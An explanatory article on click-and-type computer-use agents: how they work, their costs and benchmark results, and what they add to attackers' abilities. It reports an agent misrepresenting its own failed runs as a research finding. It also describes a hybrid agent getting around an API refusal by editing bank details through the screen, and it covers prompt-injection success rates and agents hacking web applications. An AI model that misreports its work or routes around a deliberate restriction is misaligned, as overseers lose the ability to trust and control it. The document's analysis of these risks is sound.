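# Click-and-type computer-use agents and cybersecurity

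## What a click-and-type agent is and how it differs from other software agents

A click-and-type agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its graphical interface, as a person does, by viewing the screen and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. Papers and vendors usually call it a computer-use agent. Its core is a large language model that can read images as well as text. The user gives it a task in ordinary language, such as collecting this month's invoices from a supplier's website or correcting a column in a spreadsheet.

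Other software agents work without using the screen. Some call application programming interfaces (APIs), which are defined sets of requests through which one program uses another. Command-line agents send text commands to the operating system. The same model can often use the screen, APIs and the command line, which complicates any claim about security. When an agent breaks into a web application or falls for a forged login page, the screen and mouse may have been essential, or the same model might have done so with any tools. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what working through the screen involves.

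### The loop

The software around the model, called the harness, captures the screen and sends the image to the model with the user's request. The model interprets the image and returns a proposed action, for instance a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top. The harness performs the click and captures the screen again. The model can then check the new image for the intended result, and it proposes the next action. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* describes the same cycle and lists a history of recent actions among the inputs. The cycle stops when the model replies in text and requests no further action, or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds.

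The model never operates the machine directly. According to *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's current documentation for this feature of its Claude models, the customer's own application receives each requested action, translates it into real input and runs it in a virtual machine or container that the customer controls. Every click therefore passes through ordinary software, where a developer can add a check. That check has only a pair of coordinates and the latest screenshot to work from, which is often less information than a developer would want.

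The agent does not always take a screenshot between actions. Claude can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot request, and the harness runs them in order, stopping at the first failure. This saves time, but the text goes wherever the click put the cursor, even if that is the wrong place. A single batch can complete a multi-step operation, so Anthropic advises developers who want a human to approve consequential steps to ask before each action in the batch. Even an agent that takes a screenshot after every action sees only a series of still images. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, which dates from the first release, compared this view to a flipbook and noted that the model can miss short-lived notifications.

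Models accept images only up to a certain size, so the harness often shrinks the screenshot and then has to convert the model's click coordinates back to the full-size screen. Anthropic's sample code, for example, uses a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels and a limit of 1.15 million pixels per image, which gives a scale factor of √(1,150,000 / (1512 × 982)), or about 0.88. If the model outputs a click at (1000, 600), the harness must divide both numbers by 0.88 and click at about (1136, 682). Without the division, the click lands 136 pixels too far left and 82 too high, which is enough to hit a different field on a dense form.

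### Actions and observations

A click-and-type agent has a short list of actions. Anthropic's current set has 17: five kinds of click, moving the pointer, dragging, pressing and releasing the left button as separate actions, scrolling, typing, key combinations, holding a key, waiting, and three that only gather information (a screenshot, a zoomed view of one region, and the cursor's position). *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a test environment of real desktop programs that many later studies reuse. Its agents write the same kinds of action as short lines of Python code, plus WAIT, DONE for a finished task, and FAIL for a task the agent judges impossible. Neither list has an action specific to suppliers, payments or files.

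Observations come in three kinds. The simplest is a screenshot. The second is an accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen, which operating systems and browsers provide for screen readers and other assistive software. The third is a screenshot on which software has drawn a numbered box around each control (papers say "set-of-marks"), so the model can pick a number instead of estimating a position. In some configurations of *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), another test environment, the software builds these marks from the accessibility tree by extracting each element's name, type and position. In others, a vision model finds the controls from the pixels alone.

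Researchers differ on whether to give agents screenshots alone or to add the accessibility tree. *AgentHijack* (2026), a test of how well agents cope with disturbed screens, uses only screenshots because they require no additional information and match what a person perceives. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work, adds the tree in its main experiments because it helps the model locate the right control, a step known as grounding. Xie and colleagues found that the extra information helped some models and misled others.

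No single kind of input shows an agent everything on a page. AI Engineer's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers, describes a demonstration with a deceptive button in an advertisement. The label marking the advertisement as sponsored was part of an image, so the structural description of the page omitted it. The screenshot included the label but could omit anything outside the visible part of the page.

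Xie and colleagues describe this arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process, (S, O, A, T, R). *HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form for agents that attack web applications. S is the set of states the computer can be in, O the set of possible observations and A the set of actions. T is the transition function, which gives the next state from the current state and an action. "Markov" means that the next state depends on nothing earlier. R is the reward, a number between 0 and 1 that a checking script awards according to how the task ended. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and chooses an action a_t, the computer moves to state s_{t+1}, and the agent receives o_{t+1}.

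Partial observability causes trouble because different states can look the same on screen. A form displays a new account number as soon as someone types it, before the program has saved it, so an agent that relies on the screen image may stop too early. The reward function R exists only in tests. In an office, no script checks the outcome unless somebody writes one, and the agent stops when the model's output marks the work as complete.

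### One task by four routes

In an invented example, a clerk wants to change the bank details of a supplier, Harlow Timber, in the company's accounting program. The supplier list also contains a company called Harlow Timber Supplies. An error or fraud here would send the next payment to the wrong recipient.

Software using an API can update the bank details of supplier 4471 by sending one request with the new account number. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agent research (Zhu and Cai, 2026), calls this the most legible interface an agent can have. The call specifies the operation and its arguments, and the service can authenticate the caller, validate the request, record it and return a structured answer. But Zhu and Cai point out that the arguments can be valid and still wrong. For example, the service will accept a well-formed account number that belongs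 to a thief.

An agent that uses shell commands runs the accounting program's own command-line utility, if the vendor supplies one. Otherwise, it may be able to write the new number directly into the program's database. This is quick and exact, but it may bypass rules that only the program enforces, such as a requirement that a second person approve the change.

Robotic process automation (RPA) replays steps that someone has written or recorded. The script opens the supplier screen, searches for 4471, presses Edit, moves to the third field, pastes the number and saves. Like a click-and-type agent, it works through the graphical interface, but its author made every decision in advance.

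The click-and-type agent starts from the clerk's sentence. It opens the supplier list, reads two similar names, decides which one the clerk meant, finds the Edit button on that row, replaces the old number and clicks Save. If a dialog requires a reason, the agent reads it and types one. Then it checks whether the new number is there.

| | API call | Shell command | RPA script | Click-and-type agent |
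|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Operations the vendor chose to expose | Whatever the operating-system account can run or write | Screens for which someone wrote steps | Almost any control the signed-in user can see |
| Precision | Exact record and field | Exact, if the command is right | Exact while the layout holds | Depends on reading the screen and hitting the right control |
| Speed | One request | One or a few commands | A fixed run of quick steps | Many rounds, most with a model decision |
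| What breaks it | A retired version of the API | A changed utility or database layout | A moved field or an unexpected dialog | Ambiguous screens, late pop-ups, misread text |
| Permissions | Can differ for each operation | Rights of the operating-system or database account | Rights of the account that the script uses | Rights of the signed-in user |
| Typical log | Caller, operation, arguments, result | Text of the command | Step and outcome | Coordinates and keystrokes, with screenshots if someone keeps them |

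The reason to accept the other traits in the last column is that screen agents can operate software that has no API. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, a comparison from Microsoft, recommend API agents wherever stable interfaces exist and screen agents for old or proprietary software that offers none. API agents are often faster, they write, because a single call can do what takes a screen agent a series of menus, clicks and keystrokes. In a June 2025 study cited in AI Engineer's guide, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang timed one screen agent on 37 *OSWorld* tasks and found that planning and reflection took roughly 75 to 94 per cent of the elapsed time, depending on the application, so faster clicking would have saved relatively little.

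How brittle a click-and-type agent seems depends on what it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues rate screen agents as prone to breaking when a vendor redesigns an interface, which is fair in comparison with a versioned API. But agents seem less brittle than recorded scripts, because they can search for a button that has moved. Agents and scripts also tend to fail differently. If an expected field is missing, a script will often halt with an error, whereas an agent may choose a plausible substitute and continue. Halting is much better if the field is for a supplier's bank details.

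The most important difference for security is that the same click can do different things at different times. An instruction such as "Update the bank details of supplier 4471" specifies the same operation whenever it is sent, but a click at (512, 742) acts on whatever the program has put at that point at that moment. That might be Save or, if the list has reloaded and shifted by one row, the Edit button for Harlow Timber Supplies. According to Zhu and Cai, a click's meaning can change with the agent's reading of the image, which window has focus, timing, layout, passing notifications and hidden application state. Keystrokes have the same weakness. In an example from AI Engineer's guide, an agent prepares to press the space bar on a button labelled "Open report", but a dialog opens first and takes the focus, so the key press lands on Cancel. Checking the screen again just before acting shortens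 the interval in which this can happen but does not eliminate it.

An agent's permissions also depend on whether it works through an API or a screen. With an API, a company can issue a credential that lets the agent read supplier records but not edit bank details. Screen tools restrict types of interface action instead. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* lets a developer exclude individual actions, and Anthropic's toolset lets a developer disable any of its 17 entries. A developer can forbid dragging, for example, but can't use these settings to forbid only changes to a supplier's bank details, because the click that makes such a change is the same type of action as the click that opens the supplier's address. To set that narrower limit, the company has to give the agent a user account in the accounting program that can't edit those fields, which works only if the program lets it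 restrict rights that finely.

Zhang and colleagues count transparency as an advantage of screen agents because every click happens in view, so a person can watch and intervene, whereas API calls usually run out of sight. This helps someone watching live, but an auditor who reads the log a month later has a harder job. Anthropic recommends that developers log every action with its parameters and result, but the documented result of a successful click can be as bare as "OK", which leaves only the click's coordinates and that result. Without a screenshot from that moment, the auditor can't tell which button was clicked. The accounting program keeps its own history, which will show the change under the clerk's name if the agent worked in the clerk's account. According to a copy of Google's documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026), each action from the Gemini 3.5 Flash model includes an "intent"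 field that explains the step. This makes the log easier to interpret, but the field contains only the model's description of the intended action, which would be the same whether or not the click hit its target.

### Hard cases

Many products don't fit neatly into one column, such as browser agents that read the structure of a page. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives Claude the page's accessibility tree with a reference for each element, so the model can request a click on "ref_2" without locating anything in an image. Playwright, a widely used library for driving browsers, offers agents the same method. This still counts as click-and-type, because the tree describes the buttons and fields that a person would see, and the agent operates them as a user would. If the page changes, a click at an out-of-date coordinate lands on whatever has taken the control's place, whereas an out-of-date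 reference should produce an error, after which the model reads the page again. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends references where the page has a usable tree and coordinates where it does not, as with remote desktops and interfaces that a page draws as a single picture.

The same toolset includes a function, off by default, that runs JavaScript inside the page. An agent is not a click-and-type agent while it uses this function, because code can reach things that no button exposes. The term "click-and-type" therefore describes individual steps more accurately than whole products.

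Coding agents that open a browser show this even more clearly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a model that operates computers in two ways, by writing code for libraries such as Playwright and by issuing mouse and keyboard commands in response to screenshots. In one demonstration, it wrote a theme-park game and then play-tested it in a browser, placing and removing paths and checking that the simulated guests and queues responded. Most of that work was programming. Anthropic likewise connects its coding agent, Claude Code, to Chrome. If such an agent finds a security flaw, the result alone does not show whether the browser was decisive or merely convenient.

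A click-and-type agent with a full desktop can also open a terminal window and type commands into it. One of the sample actions in *OSWorld* is the key combination that opens a terminal on Ubuntu Linux. Ren and colleagues gave their agents a desktop with professional security tools. Anthropic's introductory example for computer use includes a command shell and a text editor as well as the mouse and keyboard, and Anthropic notes that Claude typically uses them together.

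Some agents are hybrids that prefer APIs and fall back on the screen. Zhang and colleagues describe UFO, a Windows agent that uses an application's API when one exists and clicks through the interface when none does. They find this arrangement promising, and for ordinary office work it probably is. Zhu and Cai warn that unless the same policy covers both routes, the fallback lets the agent bypass the controls. In the supplier case, the company has issued an API credential that cannot edit bank details, so the server refuses the request. A hybrid that treats the refusal as a missing function opens the supplier screen under the clerk's login and makes the change there, bypassing the company's one deliberate restriction without any attacker being involved.

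The term "computer-use agent" can be confusing because some research papers apply it to systems that only type shell commands. Findings about those systems are not evidence about agents that work through a screen. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested CoAct-1, a framework that can divide work between an agent that clicks and an agent that writes code. They switched the coding agent off because it never receives a screenshot. Most of the dangers in their tasks appear on the screen, so they would have learned nothing useful from its behaviour.

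Zhu and Cai treat any result as a property of a configured system S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates the task. (This S is not the set of states above.) To attribute an effect to graphical control, a researcher should keep M, E and U fixed and change only the part of H that supplies the screen, mouse and keyboard. Comparing a screen agent built on one model with a shell agent built on another does not isolate the effect of graphical control.

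### From a separate feature to a standard one

Programs that operate other programs through the screen are much older than language models. AI Engineer's guide traces them back to Eager, a 1990 system that noticed a user's repetitive actions and offered to continue them, and to Sikuli, which in 2009 let scripts find a button by searching the screen for its picture. In 2017, World of Bits gave learning agents small web tasks, with pixels and page structure as input and pointer and keyboard actions as output. Modern agents use the same arrangement, but those earlier agents lacked general competence.

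On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a public beta of computer use for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, announced in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). It was the first widely noticed product of the current kind. The company had trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and reported that the skill carried over to other software surprisingly quickly. Teaching it to count pixels accurately was critical. The model could not yet drag or zoom, but both are now standard actions.

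At launch, Anthropic described computer use as mainly lowering the barrier to applying skills a model already has, not as fundamentally increasing those skills. The claim came from a vendor justifying a release and concerned a model that was slow and error-prone at the task. It is still a useful hypothesis because it predicts that screen control will matter most where access was the obstacle and least where knowledge was.

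OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with the model described in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). The model powered a web agent named Operator, which was first available to Pro plan subscribers in the United States. OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as submitting an order or sending an email, and to decline certain higher-risk tasks, such as banking transactions, so it might well have stopped at Harlow Timber's account number.

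These early systems were separate models or experimental features, but during 2026 computer use moved into general-purpose models. GPT-5.4, released in March, was OpenAI's first general model with computer use built in. In June, Google announced that it had moved the function from a standalone Gemini 2.5 model into its main Flash model (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). Anthropic's August 2026 toolset no longer requires the beta setting that earlier versions did. This is simpler for users, but it makes improvements harder to attribute. The same model now clicks, writes code and calls APIs, so a new generation's better score may reflect better reasoning as much as better clicking. OpenAI credits part of GPT-5.4's improvement at computer use to better general visual perception.

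### Terms that the security research relies on

In a logged-in session, a website or program treats every action as coming from the signed-in user. Once such a session is open, the agent needs no password of its own, and the service may be unable to tell its clicks from the user's. Products differ in how much of the user's logged-in access they give the agent. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes two options in the company's desktop app. One is an extension that works in the user's own browser, with the accounts already open there. The other is a separate browser that starts without the user's tabs or passwords. Users can copy logins into the separate browser site by site, and logins for banking, email and single sign-on sites are left out unless users choose to include them.

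Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content an agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. Screen agents are exposed to it because their loop feeds the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page to the same model. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

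Attack success rate is the share of attempts or scenarios in which an attack reaches its goal, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it counts. Ding and colleagues ran each of their 300 tasks three times and counted the attack as successful if at least one run caused harm. They required a concrete harmful outcome, so an agent that opened a phishing page but entered nothing counted as safe. By this measure, the attack success rate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet was 73.0 per cent. Because one harmful run out of three was enough, a study that scored each run separately could report anything from about 24 to 73 per cent for the same behaviour.

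## Why companies build and buy agents that work through the screen

A company that wants software to do part of a clerk's job can pay programmers to connect its systems, or it can buy an agent that uses those systems through the screen, as the clerk does. The argument for the agent has four premises. First, much useful software has no adequate API. Second, an agent with a general skill at using screens can work across different programs without help from their owners. Third, agents are now reliable and cheap enough for real work. Fourth, because an agent does an employee's work, its seller can compete for the money companies spend on wages, which is usually far more than they spend on software.

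All four premises are partly true, but they don't always hold for the same task. For example, an insurer's thirty-year-old claims system may have no API but be so unusual that an agent keeps making mistakes in it.

### Software without an adequate API

A program's API may not meet a company's needs. In the supplier example, the accounting program's API might let software read supplier records but not change bank details, or the vendor might sell API access only with a more expensive edition. Many older desktop programs have no API. Companies also depend on websites they don't own, such as a customer's invoicing portal or a government form, and they can rarely persuade the owner to build an API for them.

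Whether a program has a suitable API depends on what a company needs to do with it, so counting programs with and without APIs would not show how often an agent needs the screen. Vendors' own examples are mixed. OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling out online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar and checking that a website's features work. Online forms are a good example of software without a suitable API. Calendars and customer databases mostly aren't, because the leading products have had APIs for years. Companies may still prefer the screen for these because it is quicker to start with. The user has already signed in, whereas using the API means registering an application, obtaining a credential and perhaps waiting for the IT department.

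Website testing is a reason to use the screen even when an API is available. A tester needs to know whether a customer can find and press the Submit button, and an API call would return a correct answer even if a cookie banner covered the button.

### The break-even point

Suppose that connecting a program through its API costs F once, and that each task then costs a. A screen agent needs no integration but costs g per task, and g is larger than a. For N tasks, the screen costs Ng and the API costs F + Na, so the screen is cheaper as long as

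N < F / (g − a)

For example, suppose F is $20,000 and a is $0.50, both invented figures, and g is $15.70. Simular, which makes screen agents, reported that last figure as its own agent's cost per task on OSWorld 2.0, a demanding test. Steel, which provides browsers for agents, lists it in a public table of results. The break-even point is then 20,000 / 15.20, or about 1,316 tasks. A company that does the job 25 times a month would need more than four years to reach that number, so it should use the screen. One that does the job 1,000 times a month would reach it in about six weeks.

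The rule applies to each program separately. A company with 9,000 tasks a year spread evenly over 30 programs would pay $600,000 to connect them all, while using the screen would add only $136,800 a year in running costs. If all 9,000 tasks were in one program, a single $20,000 integration would avoid that same $136,800 a year. Screen agents therefore suit a company's many little-used programs better than the few that its staff use all day.

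The answer is sensitive to g. Simular's figure is for workflows that typically take a person more than an hour and a half, and changing one bank account takes much less time. If the screen cost $1 per task, the break-even point would rise to 40,000 tasks. But a long workflow through an API also needs a model to make decisions, so $0.50 per task may be too low for the API. At $5, the break-even point in the original example would be about 1,869 tasks.

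F isn't really a one-off cost, because vendors retire old versions of their APIs and someone has to update the connection. Screen agents also have set-up costs, such as the work of confining an agent that runs in somebody's logged-in account. A more serious weakness of the rule is that it treats both routes as always completing the task.

### One skill for many programs

A screen agent saves the cost of integration only if it can use programs that nobody has prepared for it. Anthropic reported that training on a calculator and a text editor carried over to other software, an early sign that this might work. Better evidence has since come from broader tests such as *OSWorld*, whose programs include a word processor, an image editor, a code editor and a web browser. A single general model can now operate all of them without a separate connector for each.

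These are popular programs, though, with manuals and forum answers online, so a model may have learned a good deal about an image editor's menus before it ever clicked on one. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe an experiment that partly addresses this problem. Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen had models play Slay the Spire, a card strategy game, by clicking on the screen. GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of its runs at the basic difficulty. Because the game is almost ten years old, Ou and Chen also tried its sequel, which came out in 2026 and which the models know less about. Astra won 35 per cent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, where top human players win about 95 per cent. Prior knowledge can't explain all of that, although a sequel is a fairly easy test of transfer.

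Business software can rely on conventions that nothing on the screen explains, a problem that games mostly don't have. For example, staff who use an in-house claims system may all know that a customer name in capitals means a closed account. An agent that is good at using menus still wouldn't know this. An API connection wouldn't explain it either, but the programmer who built the connection would probably have talked to someone in the office first.

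### How reliable the agents are

The large developers all use versions of *OSWorld* to measure how well their agents use a computer. Each task starts on a virtual machine prepared for it, for instance with a document open in a word processor. The agent receives an instruction, such as to double-space the first two paragraphs, and when it stops, a script checks the resulting file or setting. In 2024, Xie and colleagues reported that people completed 72.4 per cent of the tasks and the best model about 12 per cent. OpenAI reported 38.1 per cent for its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025.

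Later scores come from a repaired version of the benchmark, which its maintainers, XLANG Lab, describe in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). About ten people spent roughly two months on some 300 reported faults. Websites had changed or had started blocking automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scripts rejected correct work. In the line-spacing task, for example, it shouldn't matter whether the agent also changes the blank line between the two paragraphs. Any company that wants to check an agent's work automatically has to do the same kind of work, and XLANG Lab had the advantage of a fixed list of mostly short tasks.

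Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results. OpenAI's January 2025 model scored 31.3 per cent in the re-run, with a limit of 50 steps, so scores from before and after the repair aren't directly comparable. On the repaired test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9 per cent in October 2025, Sonnet 4.6 72.1 per cent in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5 86.0 per cent in August. These models worked from screenshots alone, with no accessibility tree and no code. Fable 5's score is well above the human baseline, but that baseline comes from the original study. XLANG Lab did not retest people after removing the faults, and people would presumably have scored higher too.

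The 2025 results also suggest that trouble locating on-screen controls was holding agents back. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model without special training in computer use, completed 23.0 per cent of the tasks within 100 steps. Paired with Jedi-7B, a small model that locates controls, it completed 51.0 per cent. The reasoning model was the same, so poor aim had probably made o3 fail more than half of the tasks it could otherwise have done.

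*OSWorld2.0*, published in June 2026, describes 108 new workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The tasks include submitting a reimbursement claim in an expense system and filling in a student visa application. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original benchmark. Scripts check an average of 27 points per task. The strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every check, while the partial score gives credit for the share of checks passed.

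The best agent in the paper, running on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6 per cent under strict scoring and 54.8 per cent with partial credit. GPT-5.5 finished about 13 per cent of the tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, it had scored 78.7 per cent, according to a table of company-reported results from R&D World (2026).

The agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. These mistakes had replaced clicking as the main difficulty, and a model working through an API could make all of them. This suggests that recent gains on long tasks come largely from better general models rather than from graphical control.

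Scores have risen quickly since June. The table shows some of the results that Steel has collected.

| Agent or model | Who ran the test | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark authors | 54.8% | 20.6% | Official set-up, several actions per call |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | 68.3% | 31.4% | Limit of 500 steps |
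| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release of the tasks |
| Simular Sai | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark | 73.0% | 28.25% | $15.70 per task |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2% | Not listed | Offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | Not listed | Offline tasks only, simulated delays |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |

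Steel lists no OSWorld 2.0 score for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The rows are not a fair ranking because the releases, graders and task sets differ. The harness also affects scores. In OSWorld 2.0's own tests, Opus 4.8's strict score rose from 18.5 to 20.6 per cent when it could send several actions in one call.

A buyer should look at the strict column first. Simular's agent is six points ahead of Muse Spark on the partial score but almost four behind on the strict one. On the tasks it failed, Fable 5.1 still passed about 62 per cent of the checks on average, calculated from its two scores as (77.9 − 41.7) / (100 − 41.7). Partly correct work can be hard to tell from finished work. For example, an expense claim with every receipt attached but the wrong cost centre looks fine until the accounts department rejects it.

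OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's time is less than half the human median of 1.6 hours, although OpenAI simulated the delays and used only the tasks that work without internet access. The time saved may not matter when an agent runs overnight, and even 40 minutes is far too long for somebody waiting at a service desk.

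### What a completed task costs

The break-even rule compares two kinds of software. A company may be more interested in whether the agent is cheaper than the person who does the job now. Let h be the cost of a person doing the task, p the agent's strict success rate and c the cost of checking its work. If a person redoes every failed task from the beginning, the agent route costs g + c + (1 − p)h on average. That is less than h only when

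ph > g + c

At an assumed $40 an hour, a 1.6-hour workflow costs $64 in labor. Simular's strict score is 0.2825, so its agent would save an average of 0.2825 × $64, or $18.08, per task. The agent costs $15.70 per task, plus the cost of checking its work. If checking were free, the company would save $2.38 per task. Five minutes of checking by an employee would cost $3.33 and turn that saving into a loss.

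The assumption about failures could be wrong in either direction. An employee can often finish a half-done task without starting again, in which case the agent saves more than the formula predicts. But if the agent pays the wrong company, such as Harlow Timber Supplies instead of Harlow Timber, someone has to get the money back, and that could cost more than hundreds of successful tasks saved.

Cheap models do not necessarily solve the problem. According to Steel, running the benchmark's 108 tasks cost from about $259 with MiniMax M3 to $3,870 with Claude Opus 4.7, or about $2.40 to $36 per task. But MiniMax M3 completed only five tasks, so each completed task cost $52, slightly less than the $56 for Simular's agent. Including five minutes of checking per attempt raises the cost per completed task to $124 for MiniMax M3 and $67 for Simular. MiniMax M3's figure rises more because someone also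 has to inspect its 103 failures.

Prices for the best models are falling. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic estimates a saving of 25 per cent over Fable 5 for typical work. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company cut its price again two months later, from $10 to $8 per million tokens of input and from $50 to $40 per million of output. Tokens are the small pieces of text, or their image equivalents, that a model processes. If Simular's cost also fell by a fifth, to $12.56, the break-even point against the API would rise from 1,316 tasks to about 1,658.

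However, the price per token is a poor guide to the price of a task. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* notes that two published comparisons of these models reached opposite conclusions about which was cheaper. The cost varied with the prompt, the amount of reasoning, the harness and how much earlier input the system could reuse at a discount. The best models remain too expensive for much routine work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks can't justify the price of Fable 5.2.

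### Competing for wages

An employee's time on one such workflow may cost more than a month's licence for the software they use to do it. A seller who charges for finished work rather than software can therefore ask for part of the $64 instead of competing for the licence fee. The amount a seller can charge depends heavily on the agent's strict success rate, because the most a company should pay per attempt is ph − c. With the figures above, that is $14.75 at Simular's strict success rate and $54.27 at a rate of 90 per cent.

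Graphical control helps because jobs span multiple programs. Suppose an agent can do nine steps of a job through APIs, but the tenth exists only as a button in an old program. Without screen control, the company still needs a person who understands the case well enough to press the button correctly. Screen control may therefore determine whether the company can hand over the whole job, even if it accounts for a small share of the agent's actions.

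The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects to measure how much paid work agents can complete. Human judges compare the agent's work on each project with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index first appeared, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent with the help of a better harness. The projects include architecture, video, data analysis and web applications, so the rise is evidence about capable models with good tools in general, but only weak evidence about their use of a mouse and keyboard.

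Results are similar for office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which six models did 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work and were held to the standards it applies to its employees. The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65 per cent of the items on the grading list, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

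The models failed mostly through poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, and then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of the institute's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the newer models, and again none of the six met the employee standard. The standard is demanding, and a research institute's tasks are more open-ended than most clerical work, so an agent that can't design a good experiment may still be able to enter invoices.

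Benchmarks don't show how many companies regularly use screen agents, and vendors choose which customers to quote in launch announcements. Epoch AI offers a small example of actual adoption. Hong and colleagues explain that the institute removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step of the job in its daily work, without replacing the employee.

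### What could replace the screen

One objection to screen-based agents is that companies should fix their software instead of paying a model to click through it. APIs are faster and leave clearer records, and two developments are making them cheaper to use. First, standard connectors are spreading. With the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 and other large developers have adopted, a software vendor can describe its program's functions once, and any compatible agent can then call them. Second, the models that operate screens can also write the code that connects two systems.

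Ready-made connectors and coding agents both reduce F, the cost of integration. If either cut it from $20,000 to $1,000, the break-even point in the earlier example would fall from 1,316 tasks to 66. Cheaper models raise the break-even point by reducing g. Better models reduce both F and g, so progress in AI does not by itself favour the screen.

Code also helps agents on tasks that researchers designed for the screen. On the leaderboard that Yutori reproduces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 per cent by clicking and typing alone. An agent from the company Pointer scored 81.5 per cent with the same model by also using code, though its harness may have differed in other ways. Results for Claude Opus 4.5 are mixed. One agent scored 67.1 per cent with it using only the screen, and three that could also write code scored 66.0, 74.5 and 76.3. An agent that uses code has the highest score on the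 leaderboard, 90.2 per cent. A company that limits its agent to clicking and typing is probably giving up some reliability.

Site owners can also block agents, which weakens the premise that agents need no help from a program's owner. When XLANG Lab repaired its benchmark, it found shopping and travel sites that blocked agents as robots or required visitors to prove they were human. The maintainers replaced some of these sites with similar ones that were easier to reach, such as one ticket seller for another. A company can't switch sites if its customer requires invoices through a particular portal. Some owners also take legal action, as Amazon did when it sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

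Whether graphical control is a stopgap depends largely on why the API is missing or unsuitable. If customers use a program heavily and the vendor just hasn't built an API yet, agents will need the screen only until someone builds a connector or a customer pays for one. They will need it for longer in programs that each company uses only occasionally, though inexpensive generated code could take over much of that work too. Some tasks concern the interface itself, such as testing a website or working out why a colleague's settings page shows an error. The break-even calculation doesn't apply to these tasks because an API can't do them.

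The least certain case is a site whose owner could offer an API but prefers not to, perhaps because the business depends on people looking at its pages. Companies have a strong reason to use screen agents there, since they have no other way to automate the work, but the owner has an equally strong reason to detect and block them.

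## What graphical control adds to an attacker's abilities

Attackers, like companies, often need to use software whose owner offers them no API. A thief who has stolen the clerk's password can open the accounting program and replace Harlow Timber's account number without exploiting a flaw in any software. A different thief might find a flaw in the company's web server and run code on it through a text connection, without using a graphical interface. An agent's ability to click and type could help a good deal with the first attack but hardly at all with the second.

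The attack on the server takes skill, meaning the ability to find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. The attack on the accounting program takes reach, meaning the ability to act where only a screen is available, as can be the case with administration consoles, remote desktops and business applications. Most research on AI and hacking measures skill. Some of these studies also call shell agents "computer-use agents", so readers can easily attribute the shell agents' results to mouse and keyboard control.

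Graphical control makes attackers more capable only if some steps of an attack need a screen and agents can carry them out. Those steps must also have been a bottleneck, because automating something that takes a person two minutes changes little. The safeguards that developers build into and around their models must also fail to stop the agent.

### Hacking web applications from a desktop

*HackWorld* (Ren et al., October 2025) is the most direct test of screen agents as hackers. It gave agents a Linux desktop with more than 20 security tools and had them attack 36 deliberately flawed web applications from hacking competitions held between 2013 and 2023. Each application contained a flag, a secret piece of text that proves a successful attack. An agent had 30 steps to find and submit the flag, and the checking script allowed for a few wrong characters because models can misread text in an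 image.

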